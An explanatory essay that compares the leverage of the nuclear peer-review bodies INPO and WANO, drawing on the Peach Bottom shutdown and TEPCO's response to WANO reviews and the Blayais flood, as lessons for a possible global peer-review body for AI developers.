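# Why WANO has less leverage than INPO, and what that means for global AI peer review

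## What INPO and WANO are and how a peer review works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) are non-profit bodies through which companies that run nuclear power stations inspect one another. INPO covers the United States, and WANO operates worldwide. Neither is part of a government or has the power to shut down a reactor. Their main tool is the peer review, in which a team mostly from other operators measures a station against the industry's own standards of excellence rather than legal requirements.

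INPO and WANO do much the same work, but INPO has helped to force managers out of their jobs, while WANO has mostly had to persuade. A worldwide body that reviewed AI developers would start from roughly WANO's position, with members in many countries and no world government to enforce its findings.

### Founders, members and money

American utilities founded INPO in 1979, after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor's fuel. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, helped persuade them to do so. INPO recounts this history in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), filed under an international treaty. Every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which currently has 22 members.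 They pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have, and these cover most of INPO's budget of about $110 million.

The members supply people as well. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and staff on loan from the utilities, usually for 18 to 24 months, bring the total to about 375. It expected to borrow some 650 more for short assignments in 2025. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies. An outsider might expect INPO to go easy on the companies it inspects, since they pay for it, lend it staff and oversee it. INPO argues that each utility has a reason to want it to be strict with the others, because the conduct of any one of them affects all the rest.

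Nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989 in response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Lord Marshall of Goring, the head of Britain's largest utility, became chairman. WANO's charter, London office and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo date from the same year (WANO, 2019). It now has more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes WANO's reviews as INPO's with slight changes for an international setting. The operators bear much of the cost in kind, since reviewers receive only their direct expenses from the process.

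WANO's regions hold most of the power within it. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, a Governing Board sets policy, and the London office, the regional centres and a support office in Shanghai carry it out. Each region has its own board and sends three people to the Governing Board: its chair, the chief executive of its largest member and one nominee. These regional representatives fill twelve of the fifteen seats. NucNet's *Organisation’s members operate around 450 nuclear units in over 30 countries* reports a plan to turn Shanghai into a fifth regional centre. Geography mostly decides which centre an operator joins, but members can switch centres, whereas a national regulator's licensees can't choose another regulator. ChNPP, the company that runs the closed Chornobyl plant, left the Moscow centre for the Paris one.

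INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, and Steve Meng is both the centre's director and an INPO vice president, as WANO's *Atlanta Centre* notes. The centre's members include every American nuclear utility and also companies in Canada, Mexico, Argentina, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. INPO has a written policy of monitoring weak performers more closely and, if need be, putting them on a recovery plan. It expects American members to comply with this policy, while the centre's foreign members follow it voluntarily, by INPO's account in the NRC report.

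### One review from invitation to follow-up

Wahlström and colleagues described WANO's procedure as of 2003, using its documents and talks with its staff in Paris. Team sizes and the intervals between reviews have changed since then, but newer accounts fit the same sequence of steps.

A review starts with an invitation from the plant, but WANO made reviews a duty of membership in 2006 and now gives each member one every four years. WANO staff visit beforehand, and the plant prepares a package of information for each reviewer. The Kalinin station in Russia was at this stage in July 2026, ahead of a review due in November and December. A Chinese specialist who was to lead the observation of operating crews came to look at its control-room simulators, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Эксперт ВАО АЭС из Китая высоко оценил техническую базу*.

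The team in 2003 had a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each area under review, which comes to fourteen people for the minimum of six areas. INPO says a team usually has 18 to 25 people and covers operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, fire protection, industrial safety and emergency preparedness. It also reviews issues that cross departments, such as equipment reliability and leadership quality. Teams are smaller for small plants. Thirteen experts spent two weeks reviewing Russia's floating nuclear plant in the Arctic port of Pevek, according to Elmogaz's *روساتوم*, an Arabic-language news report of July 2026.

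Reviewers work from *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, a document that INPO and WANO now publish jointly and that sets targets above what regulations require. Wahlström and colleagues point out that reviewers also bring an unwritten idea of good practice from their own plants. This lets them notice things that no checklist would contain, but it also makes it hard to define what should count as a fault.

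The visit described in 2003 takes about three weeks:

- The team spends the opening week on training and on getting to know the plant.
- In the next week the reviewers watch people at work, talk to them and write down what they see. The team meets every day to discuss these observations, and each one has to survive the question "so what?" Daily meetings with plant staff serve to catch factual errors.
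- In the last week small groups chase up open questions and draft the findings. An exit representative joins at this point to make sure that the team understands and agrees on what it is about to report.

The reviewers group their observations under a smaller number of headings. From these they identify the plant's strengths, which other members may want to copy, and its "areas for improvement", the weaknesses that the team records and expects the operator to correct. As they do this, the team leader tones down blunt wording.

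The leader and the exit representative then take three to five weeks to finish the report. The leader presents it at an exit meeting to the operator's chief executive and the station manager. The chief executive's presence matters because fixing many faults takes money or staff that a station manager cannot release alone. At exit meetings for its own site visits, INPO often adds comments it calls subjective, so that the company can deal with a suspected problem before it shows up in performance.

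Under the 2003 procedure, a follow-up review took place a year to eighteen months later; WANO now schedules it at the two-year point. At that point in the American cycle, INPO sends a team with four core members, and between visits its staff track each station's data continuously. Members also expect INPO to check that they have made their corrections.

Wahlström and colleagues report that the same findings tend to recur from one review to the next. They offer three possible reasons: findings can be too abstract to connect with daily work, they can reflect dilemmas inside the organisation that have no good solution, or the plant can have too much else to do. None of these involves a manager resisting the review, so more pressure would not fix every failure. WANO's staff told them at the time that they had no settled view of how best to deal with recurring findings.

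American stations go through the same procedure. INPO's regular plant evaluations now take the form of WANO peer reviews, with the smaller INPO visits in between. INPO's greater leverage is therefore unlikely to owe much to how teams inspect, and more likely to come from what happens after the exit meeting.

### Who sees the report

In both systems the report goes to the operator under review, and outsiders cannot read it. INPO's members agree not to pass its reports outside their own organisations and to keep them out of lawsuits. Some information does reach outsiders. Members have told INPO to give copies of the reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The NRC receives some of INPO's operating data, and its staff may watch certain INPO evaluations if the plant agrees. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company first, and it commits to making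 sure the NRC learns of the breach if the company does not report it.

WANO keeps review results more confidential than INPO does. Wahlström and colleagues write that the results always stay confidential. Other members receive general lessons without the particulars. Under WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025), which covers plants that have not yet started up, the host's chief executive gets an independent picture of the plant's readiness, while other operators and governments get "generic information". WANO's head told EPRI Journal (2017) that WANO had also begun to give chief executives a confidential numerical rating after each review. None of these arrangements gives a plant's results to a national regulator.

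An operator can still publicise favourable results. The manager of the floating plant at Pevek told the press that the 2026 results put the plant among Russia's best. The news report mentioned that there were fewer areas for improvement than in 2022 but did not list them.

The argument for secrecy is that people talk more freely when outsiders won't hear them. Wahlström and colleagues compare WANO's reviews with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Governments agree to the IAEA's reviews, and the results often become public in some form, which in practice leads to "a quite diplomatic report". Secrecy therefore gives WANO an advantage in finding faults. It also means that outsiders have little way to check how often operators correct those faults, and that much of the evidence on how well the system works comes from the industry itself.

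### What a regulator can do that peers cannot

A reactor needs a licence, and a regulator can take it away. The NRC may revoke a licence for false statements or for breaking its rules, among other grounds. It can also order a licence suspended, with immediate effect if public health or safety requires it, and fine an operator up to $372,240 per violation per day. In serious cases it can ask the Attorney General to seek a court injunction or refer suspected crimes for prosecution.

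INPO's options look mild next to these. If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. The member may have to appear before INPO's own board, in front of the heads of other utilities. The last step is to suspend its membership, which does not by itself stop the reactor.

NRC inspectors check whether a plant obeys federal rules in specific areas, while INPO's reviewers judge more broadly whether the plant is excellent. A plant can fall far short of INPO's standards without breaking any rule, so even in the United States, neglecting an INPO finding does not automatically lead to a penalty. But the operator risks the same weakness turning into a violation, or into a danger that the NRC feels bound to act on.

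WANO's members have regulators too. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty for which the NRC writes its reports, requires every participating state to set up a regulatory body with adequate authority and keep it effectively separate from those who promote nuclear energy. Japanese and French operators need licences, just as American ones do. It is unclear whether any of these regulators backs WANO's findings, so that an operator who ignores one has reason to expect its own government to penalise it.

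### Leverage as a sum

Leverage, in this comparison, is a reviewer's ability to make an organisation act on a finding when it would rather not. A simple inequality captures the main parts. An operator fixes a fault if

C < R + pS

where C is the cost of the fix, R is the cost to the operator of its peers' disapproval, p is the chance that ignoring the finding brings a penalty from outside, and S is the size of that penalty. It makes sense to count C after subtracting whatever the operator saves by having a better plant. Many repairs pay for themselves in fewer breakdowns, and for those no leverage is necessary.

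In an invented example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, the fix costs 30, peer disapproval costs 5, and the outside penalty is 365, which could represent a year's shutdown at a million dollars a day. If the probability of that penalty, p, is 0.10, the expected cost of leaving the fault is 5 + 36.5 = 41.5, so the operator makes the repair. If p is 0.01, the expected cost is 5 + 3.65 = 8.65, so the operator leaves the fault alone. The reviewers, their standards and their report are the same in both cases. The operator's choice changes at p = (30 − 5)/365, or just under 7%, so even an unlikely outside penalty can decide whether the fault is fixed.

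The size of the penalty also matters. A single violation fined at the NRC's top rate for a year would cost about $136 million. If that figure replaces the 365 and p stays at 0.10, the right-hand side falls to about 18.6, too little to justify the repair. In this example, the operator would make the repair under the threat of a shutdown but not under the threat of a fine alone.

With no outside penalty, R would have to exceed 30, six times the invented figure. Peers can raise R only if they know whom to disapprove of. According to EPRI Journal, WANO's head said in 2017 that he would like chief executives to discuss their confidential ratings with each other. Secrecy also affects p, since a regulator who never learns of a finding can hardly punish an operator for ignoring it. The confidentiality that helps reviewers find a fault can therefore weaken the operator's incentive to fix it, unless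 an outside body with power over the operator learns of the fault another way.

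## How INPO forced change at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. INPO began warning the company about the station's management at the end of 1984. The NRC ordered the station to shut down in March 1987, and the company's two most senior executives gave up their posts in early 1988. Documents from the time show which steps INPO took alone and which depended on the NRC.

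Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of the company's directors. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC that month with INPO's confidential reports attached (Austin 1988). Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given ample warning. But INPO wrote the attached reports at the time of each visit, and the company did not dispute the history. Austin wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response to the problems the NRC and INPO had raised.

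### Warnings that changed little

INPO's evaluators found signs of decline in December 1984. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Lee Everett, that managers and supervisors at the station were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers also suspected that head office would overturn any strong action they took, so they left some problems alone.

INPO brought its next evaluation forward to December 1985. The team recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs, and INPO put Peach Bottom in the lowest of its five performance categories. Of the 44 plants it had evaluated in the previous year or so, only three others had done that badly.

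The exit meeting in January 1986 went poorly. The company's managers had studied the findings in advance and came ready to dispute them. They won on four or five points, and the discussion dwelt on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett that Peach Bottom would have far more deficiencies than most plants even if a fifth of the 431 items were struck out. He added that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response. He agreed that the plant needed significant improvement and promised not to rest until INPO rated it among the best.

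So a chief executive could accept all of INPO's criticism and still not fix the plant. A small INPO team returned in April 1986 and found progress in several areas, but also more of the same behaviour. Its notes describe a technical adviser who came up behind the operator of a running reactor and kicked the back of his knee, making his legs buckle. Neither of the two supervisors responsible for the control room reprimanded the adviser.

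INPO's technical warnings could also get lost inside the company. In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO had written to utilities about such errors in December 1983 and later issued a fuller report. Peach Bottom's training coordinator had put that report on the operators' required reading list, but an operations engineer had taken it off. INPO's investigator did not think poor training had been a major factor in the error, because the training programme covered the material elsewhere.

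The NRC could impose fines, but it was getting no further. Thomas Murley, who headed its reactor office, later described its efforts in a briefing for Maryland's members of Congress. The NRC released the briefing in one file with Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, a memo recording a third-hand, unconfirmed claim. According to Murley, an inspector saw an operator at the reactor controls in June 1985 with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he was only pretending, to fool the inspector. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operators' errors, and its top staff official wrote to Everett. The NRC's chairman then met Everett privately in November 1986. Congress's auditors, in *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, count eight notices of violation and $485,000 in penalties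 at Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987.

In autumn 1986, INPO evaluated the station again and raised its rating by one step, even though the number of open findings had fallen only slightly, from 26 in 1984 to 25 in 1985 and 23 in 1986.

### The shutdown order

In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. By Pate's account, the engineers told the company's managers how the operators were behaving, without result, and then went to the NRC. Neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's own inspectors had uncovered the behavior.

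The NRC received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the plant shut down on 31 March. One reactor was already down for refuelling, and the company had 36 hours to shut the other. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that for at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties. Plant managers either knew and condoned this or should have known. The company could not restart either reactor until the NRC accepted a detailed plan.

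Operators were sleeping on duty five months before the shutdown order, about when INPO raised Peach Bottom's rating. INPO was right about the management problem for years, but it did not see how bad things had become in the control room.

If a plant lacked an adequate safety margin, the most INPO could do under its written procedure was ask the operator to shut it down. Pate's chronology records no such request to Philadelphia Electric before the NRC acted, although INPO had told the company in January 1986 that its deficiencies could combine to reduce the margin of safety.

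### From the plant to the boardroom

In April 1987, at Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of four managers from other utilities and one INPO official to advise on the recovery. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC on 7 August without first reviewing it properly with the panel.

Three weeks later Pate briefed the directors' nuclear oversight committee at its invitation. He told them that the plan blamed the wrong people. After a 20-year career in the nuclear navy, he had observed crews at every commercial light-water plant in the country, and he thought operators had much the same skills and pride in their work everywhere. He therefore attributed the behavior of Peach Bottom's operators to the climate that managers had created. The plan called for psychological assessment of the operators but not of the managers who supervised them. It would also post a quality inspector on every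 shift, which showed the operators that senior management did not trust them. The company had replaced many people at the station but, as far as INPO could see, no one important at head office.

Pate's premise about operators was a personal judgement, and the company had two arguments against his conclusion. The same head office ran a second nuclear plant, Limerick, with good results, so Peach Bottom looked like an exception. Pate argued that new plants like Limerick nearly always started well because utilities staffed them with their proven people. Austin also told Pate on 10 September that an outside consultant, the Management Analysis Company, had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the consultant's president told Pate that the problems stemmed from head office and that he had said so to Everett and Austin weeks before.

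The NRC shared Pate's objection to the plan, although INPO expected it to be less demanding. Pate warned the directors that the plan "may well lead to NRC approval to restart" without lasting change. On 11 September a senior NRC official phoned a member of the industry panel to complain that the plan put all the blame on the operators. On 14 September, four months before Pate's letter, Everett and Austin appeared before the NRC's commissioners in public, and the chairman, Lando Zech, told them he was not ready to let the plant restart. An NRC spokesman called it "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). A trade newsletter reported that some people in the industry wondered whether Zech was hinting that the executives should lose their jobs.

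INPO and the NRC disagreed, however, about independent checks. The NRC had pressed for stronger ones at the station, and the company responded with more monitors, committees and outside experts. Pate thought there were now so many that line managers would no longer feel responsible for their own staff. He pointed out that the General Electric engineers had been one such outside check, and that the operators had resented them. His argument has some merit, but those engineers had exposed the sleeping.

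### The letter and the departures

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in the autumn of 1987 and put it back in the lowest category. The company had just announced a reorganisation, and according to Pate, Everett in effect asked at the exit meeting on 29 October why INPO was bringing him all these problems so soon afterwards.

In December INPO asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation into the sleeping, and the company refused. INPO had no legal power to demand documents, so Pate telephoned Austin and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. After a long conversation, Austin let one INPO manager read the file at headquarters. The file was seven inches thick, mostly interviews that nobody had analysed in writing. Witnesses alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video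 games and held rubber-band fights there.

Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 drew on this file. He wrote that the station's staff had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable, and that operators across the country would conclude that the company had scapegoated their colleagues. He argued that hiring one outsider to run the nuclear side would not be enough, and that the company should also hold people accountable as it brought in new talent. Pate did not name anyone for dismissal, but the directors almost certainly understood whom he meant.

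Pate blamed Everett's office directly for one matter, the company's relations with its employees' association. The association's president had accused the new plant manager, a former admiral, of threatening workers who filed grievances. Pate said the accusation could cripple the manager's authority but did not discuss whether it was true. INPO's standards are about how managers run a plant, and Pate saw this labour dispute largely from management's side.

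Pate also departed from INPO's usual secrecy. He supplied a copy for every director and asked Everett to send others to the plant's co-owners, the industry's mutual insurer and three senior NRC officials, including Zech. Even then, INPO went through the company rather than sending its reports directly to the regulator.

Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised no new substantive issues. TMIA, a local campaign group, records that he resigned on 3 February, while the company called it a retirement. On 16 February Corbin McNeill, on loan from another utility, took charge of the company's nuclear operations, as NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* notes. On 7 March the board elected Joseph Paquette president and gave McNeill a permanent post. Everett announced that he would retire as chairman and chief executive after the annual meeting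 on 13 April, according to the press release that Paquette (1988) sent to the NRC. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) gives the same dates. Everett remained a director until he resigned in October, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

The timing suggests that Pate's letter mattered. But the press release gives no reason for either departure, and by January the company was already searching for an outsider to lead its nuclear side. The plant had also been shut for nine months, which gave the directors a strong reason to listen. INPO told them that their own executives were the problem, and the NRC kept the plant closed until the company had a solution.

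The NRC let the station restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, or roughly $10 million a month, in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was $1.25 million, then the largest in the NRC's history. The agency also proposed penalties of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, its first against individual operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported. In the inequality C < R + pS, the outside penalty had been a remote possibility in 1986. After the shutdown order, the company paid it every day until it satisfied the NRC.

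### How INPO's means of pressure work

INPO's numerical rating reduces a long technical report to something a director can grasp at once. Its scale in October 1987 ran from 1, the best, to 5:

| Rating | INPO's definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent overall, with no significant weaknesses |
| 2 | Exemplary overall; meets the industry's standards of excellence in many areas |
| 3 | In keeping with the high standards nuclear power requires; needs improvement in a number of areas |
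| 4 | Generally in keeping with those standards; significant weaknesses in several areas |
| 5 | Below the industry's standard of acceptable performance; safety margin measurably reduced |

INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 in January 1986, 4 that November and 5 again in October 1987. If the rating definitions were the same throughout, the 4 meant that INPO considered the plant broadly up to standard less than five months before the NRC called its continued operation an immediate threat to public safety.

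INPO sent the chief executive a chart with the rating, comparing his plant with all the others in the country. It urged him to pass this on to his directors, so the worst-performing executives were responsible for reporting their own results. INPO also disclosed ratings at its meetings of chief executives, where a poor score could embarrass an executive in front of his peers. Disclosure raises R, the harm an executive suffers from peers' disapproval. If Everett's peers knew of his plant's rating in 1986, their disapproval did not make him change enough.

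Writing to directors gets around this because directors, unlike other utilities, can replace a chief executive. In Pate's chronology, INPO does not approach Philadelphia Electric's directors until August 1987, at their invitation and more than two and a half years after the first warning. So the failure of INPO's early criticism does not prove that a blunt letter to the board would have failed in 1986. But the directors would have had less reason to act on it then, because the plant was still running and earning money.

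INPO's findings could affect a utility's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual company, so the utilities it insures share one another's losses from damaged plants. A mutual insurer can charge a badly run plant more or refuse to cover it, if it knows which plants are badly run. NEIL had made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of insurance, and in November 1984, just before the first of the critical reports, Philadelphia Electric authorised INPO to supply them. Neither Pate's letter nor Austin's covering letter mentions a higher premium or a threat to withdraw cover. Whatever NEIL did with the reports, Philadelphia Electric's behaviour did not change much before the shutdown.

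The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, also gives each company a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants. Each operator buys liability insurance for its own plant. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, called a retrospective premium, up to a cap for each reactor. The cap was $5 million per reactor when the NRC shut Peach Bottom, and Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988. A utility with two reactors could therefore owe up to $10 million, and later $126 million, for an accident at another company's plant.

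Shared liability is one reason utilities want INPO to be strict with other utilities. But the premiums do little to discipline a careless operator, who owes the same amount per reactor as everyone else, and they give other utilities no power over that operator. Whether shared liability or the regulator explains more of INPO's strength is disputed.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book on INPO, takes its title from the operators' dependence on one another. It presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success, backed by the threat of NRC action. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had already acted by the time INPO reached the directors. Pate's request that the NRC receive INPO's reports gave other chief executives a reason to take their next exit meeting seriously, because a company that ignored INPO for long enough could now expect to be asked to give the regulator its confidential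 evaluations.

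## WANO's reviews of TEPCO and its unheeded flood reports

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran three nuclear stations in Japan: Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini about 10 kilometres away, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from outside power, and 41 minutes later the first of seven tsunamis reached the site. Seawater flooded the rooms that held emergency generators and switchgear, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Much of what outsiders know about Fukushima Daiichi's dealings with WANO before the accident comes from INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), which a nine-person team from INPO, American utilities and WANO prepared at TEPCO's request.

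WANO had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice before the accident. It had also issued two reports about a December 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France, but staff at Fukushima Daiichi had decided that the reports did not apply to them.

### Six reviews before the accident

TEPCO's first analysis of the accident, in June 2012, drew complaints that it was self-justification from beginning to end. The company then set up a task force, whose findings appear in TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). This document is much harder on the company, and particularly on its former nuclear managers. It lists the outside reviews that TEPCO had before the accident, leaving out follow-up visits:

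| Reviewed | WANO | IAEA | JANTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fukushima Daini | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head office | 1 | none listed | none listed |

The Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), founded in 2005, was the Japanese industry's own body. The IAEA sends review missions only at a government's request, and the missions concentrate on operational safety.

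Fukushima Daiichi therefore had as many outside reviews as Fukushima Daini and one more than Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but its reviews may have been far apart. By 2011 WANO aimed to review every station once every six years. Felgate (2011), WANO's managing director, reported in a set of slides titled *Post-Fukushima WANO* that 21 stations had missed this target, some of them going 10 to 13 years between reviews. He did not name the stations.

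The reviewers' findings at TEPCO mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control. TEPCO says it acted on every finding, but that each fix stayed within the department concerned. If the reviewers criticised radiation control, the radiation-control staff made the improvement, and the rest of the nuclear division learned nothing from it about finding the causes of its own problems.

Staff also faced many inspections. TEPCO had created an internal audit department after admitting in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records, and the nuclear division felt that some review or audit was always going on. Employees thought the follow-up checks interfered with their normal work. They seem to have concentrated on avoiding findings, and when a reviewer did record one, they found a tidy way to close it. TEPCO doubts that the division took the results seriously or even tried to use them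 to improve.

Philadelphia Electric had disputed INPO's findings at Peach Bottom and left many of them open for years, so INPO could count the open findings. A count of TEPCO's closed findings would have made it look like a cooperative member. WANO did quite well at TEPCO's stations if the measure is whether the operator acted on WANO's findings. Pressing TEPCO harder on each finding might only have led it to close more of them.

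WANO's review of TEPCO's head office in September 2008 came closest to the underlying problem. In TEPCO's English translation, WANO commented that there was "margin for improvement in disseminating a culture of safety throughout the entire organization". TEPCO responded by adopting seven principles of safety culture, which INPO says were based on WANO's own. Staff chanted the principles as slogans at morning meetings. The president received annual reports on safety culture, none of which recorded any sign of decline.

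After the accident, the task force compared TEPCO's history with a five-stage scale of decline from the IAEA's safety advisers. It found examples of every stage, including the last, collapse. It concluded that the earlier efforts had amounted to a campaign and had not gone deep enough.

Pate had told Philadelphia Electric's directors in 1988 that the fault lay at head office. WANO's comment, as TEPCO published it, could easily be read as advice to spread an existing good culture to people lower down. The full report is confidential and may have been blunter. The task force eventually came close to Pate's view. It wrote that TEPCO had blamed its earlier scandals on middle managers and site staff, and so had no specific plan for reforming the people who ran the nuclear business.

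### The flood at Blayais

Blayais has four reactors on the Gironde estuary, north-west of Bordeaux. Its operator, Électricité de France (EDF), had designed the site's defences for a water level of 5.02 metres, which was the highest tide plus a storm surge extrapolated from decades of measurements. A dike 5.2 metres high faced the estuary, and lower dikes protected the sides.

EDF already knew that the dike was too low. The *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais*, by France's nuclear safety institute (IPSN), notes that a 1998 reassessment had raised the design level to 5.46 metres. EDF planned to raise the dike to 5.70 metres in 2000, then postponed the work to 2002. On 29 November 1999 the regional industry and environment directorate wrote to ask for an explanation.

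Four weeks later, on the evening of 27 December, an exceptionally strong storm drove waves up the estuary. The tide was well below the maximum EDF had allowed for, but the waves shifted the rocks protecting the dike and swept onto the site. The water was only about 30 centimetres deep at the worst-hit corner, but it poured through openings into a service gallery around the buildings, then spread past doors and hatches and through holes where pipes crossed the walls. The plant and local fire crews later pumped out about 90,000 cubic metres of water.

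Most of the damage was at reactors 1 and 2. Reactor 1 lost two of the four pumps that supplied its essential cooling water. At both reactors, the operator had to treat the low-pressure emergency injection pumps and the pumps that spray water inside the containment building as unavailable. Some switchboards were also out of action, and the storm had cut part of the outside power supply. A high-water alarm had reached reactor 4 at 10 p.m., but apparently nobody passed it on to the other three reactors.

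The reactors did not come close to melting, because another system kept removing heat from them throughout. IPSN estimated that if that system had failed on the morning of 28 December, the crew of reactor 1 would still have had more than ten hours to act before the core melted. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power* lists the flood as level 2 on the international scale of nuclear events, on which Fukushima Daiichi reached the top level, 7. Blayais was important because a shallow flood had disabled several safety systems at once, including pumps that were supposed to back one another up.

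### Why TEPCO set the reports aside

WANO issued two reports on the lessons of the Blayais flood, one of which made specific recommendations for all nuclear operators to consider. Staff at Fukushima Daiichi reasoned that the flood had come from a particular combination of wind and river conditions, whereas their plant stood on an ocean. They also thought that the regulations and the plant's design basis, the conditions it was built to withstand, already covered high winds.

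TEPCO's managers told INPO that staff screened such reports by checking whether the direct causes of an event were present at TEPCO's stations. If they were not, staff marked the report as needing no action. INPO advised asking whether anything else could produce the same consequences. TEPCO adds that senior managers took no part in the first round of screening, so nobody with a wider view of the company's risks was likely to ask that question.

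The staff's reasons were true but incomplete. TEPCO's staff relied on their own design basis to dismiss the evidence from Blayais, where the flood had shown that a design basis meant to cover high water was wrong. French engineers took this as the main lesson. Vial and Rebour write in *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* that the flood called into question the design bases on which France's flood protection rested.

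INPO thinks that TEPCO might have considered some of the repairs at Blayais for Fukushima if it had looked at the consequences of the flood. They and the other measures that French authorities called for or checked include:

- changes to cable galleries, and to the places where cables pass through walls, so that they resist flooding;
- watertight doors to stop water spreading between rooms, which IPSN wanted strong enough to withstand its pressure;
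- a reliable system to warn the plant of a coming flood;
- higher embankments, temporary dams and seals between buildings, which ASN, the French regulator, lists among the work that followed at French sites.

It is uncertain how much these measures would have helped. The tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. That implies water four or five metres deep, compared with 30 centimetres at Blayais. Doors that could hold back the flood at Blayais might well have given way at Fukushima, and the tsunami also wrecked the seawater intake, which doors would not have protected. INPO claims only that TEPCO might have considered the measures. Still, considering them seriously would have raised the question of how deep the water could get.

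TEPCO had other warnings of the same kind, one of them from its own site. In 1991 seawater from a corroded pipe flooded part of reactor 1's turbine building and disabled an emergency diesel generator. In 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost all power after its outside supply failed and its emergency generators did not start. TEPCO said its own maintenance made such an accident very unlikely, and Japan's regulators accepted this. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of a plant at Madras. TEPCO did not formally evaluate that event because it had the lowest rating on the international scale, but the company began a long-term review of how watertight its pumps and motors were.

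TEPCO did act on a lesson when its own plant was damaged. After an earthquake hit Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007, it put up earthquake-resistant emergency buildings at all its stations and installed connections that let fire engines pump water into the reactors. INPO calls these improvements vital to the response in 2011. But TEPCO did not make its battery rooms watertight, because it prioritized work that would directly keep the reactors running for more of the year.

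### When fixing a fault looks dangerous

TEPCO gives three further reasons for its passive response to Blayais. More safety measures would have cost money and created extra work. TEPCO also feared that if it acknowledged that conditions could exceed the plant's design, it might have to shut down for a long time or even lose its permit. This third reason matters most for any comparison with INPO.

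In the earlier invented example, the operator made a repair costing 30 because leaving the fault alone had an expected cost of 41.5: 5 in peer disapproval and 36.5 from a 10% chance of a shutdown.

If the operator also sees a 10% chance that making the repair, and so admitting the danger, will bring on the same shutdown, the cost of acting rises to 30 + 36.5 = 66.5, while the cost of doing nothing stays at 41.5. The operator does nothing, because the shutdown risk is now the same either way and the repair costs 30, while avoiding peer disapproval is worth only 5.

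The threat of a long shutdown eventually helped INPO at Peach Bottom, but TEPCO says a similar threat discouraged its managers from taking WANO's reports seriously. The power to close plants therefore helps a peer reviewer only if operators expect it to be used more severely against those who ignore a danger than against those who admit one.

### Scope and force

WANO failed at TEPCO in two separate ways. One was that it could not enforce its advice. After Blayais, WANO could recommend flood protection but could not require it, and INPO's account mentions no action by WANO after Fukushima Daiichi's staff set the reports aside. Setting such reports aside was not unusual. Felgate said that 62% of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to lessons already in circulation.

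In France, the same flood led to a report for each site setting out what EDF had to do, and inspectors from ASN, the regulator, checked whether EDF had met the deadlines. They found that some sites had made all the changes. The comparison with TEPCO is imperfect, since EDF had suffered the flood itself and needed little convincing. An official letter had also failed to get the dike raised before the storm.

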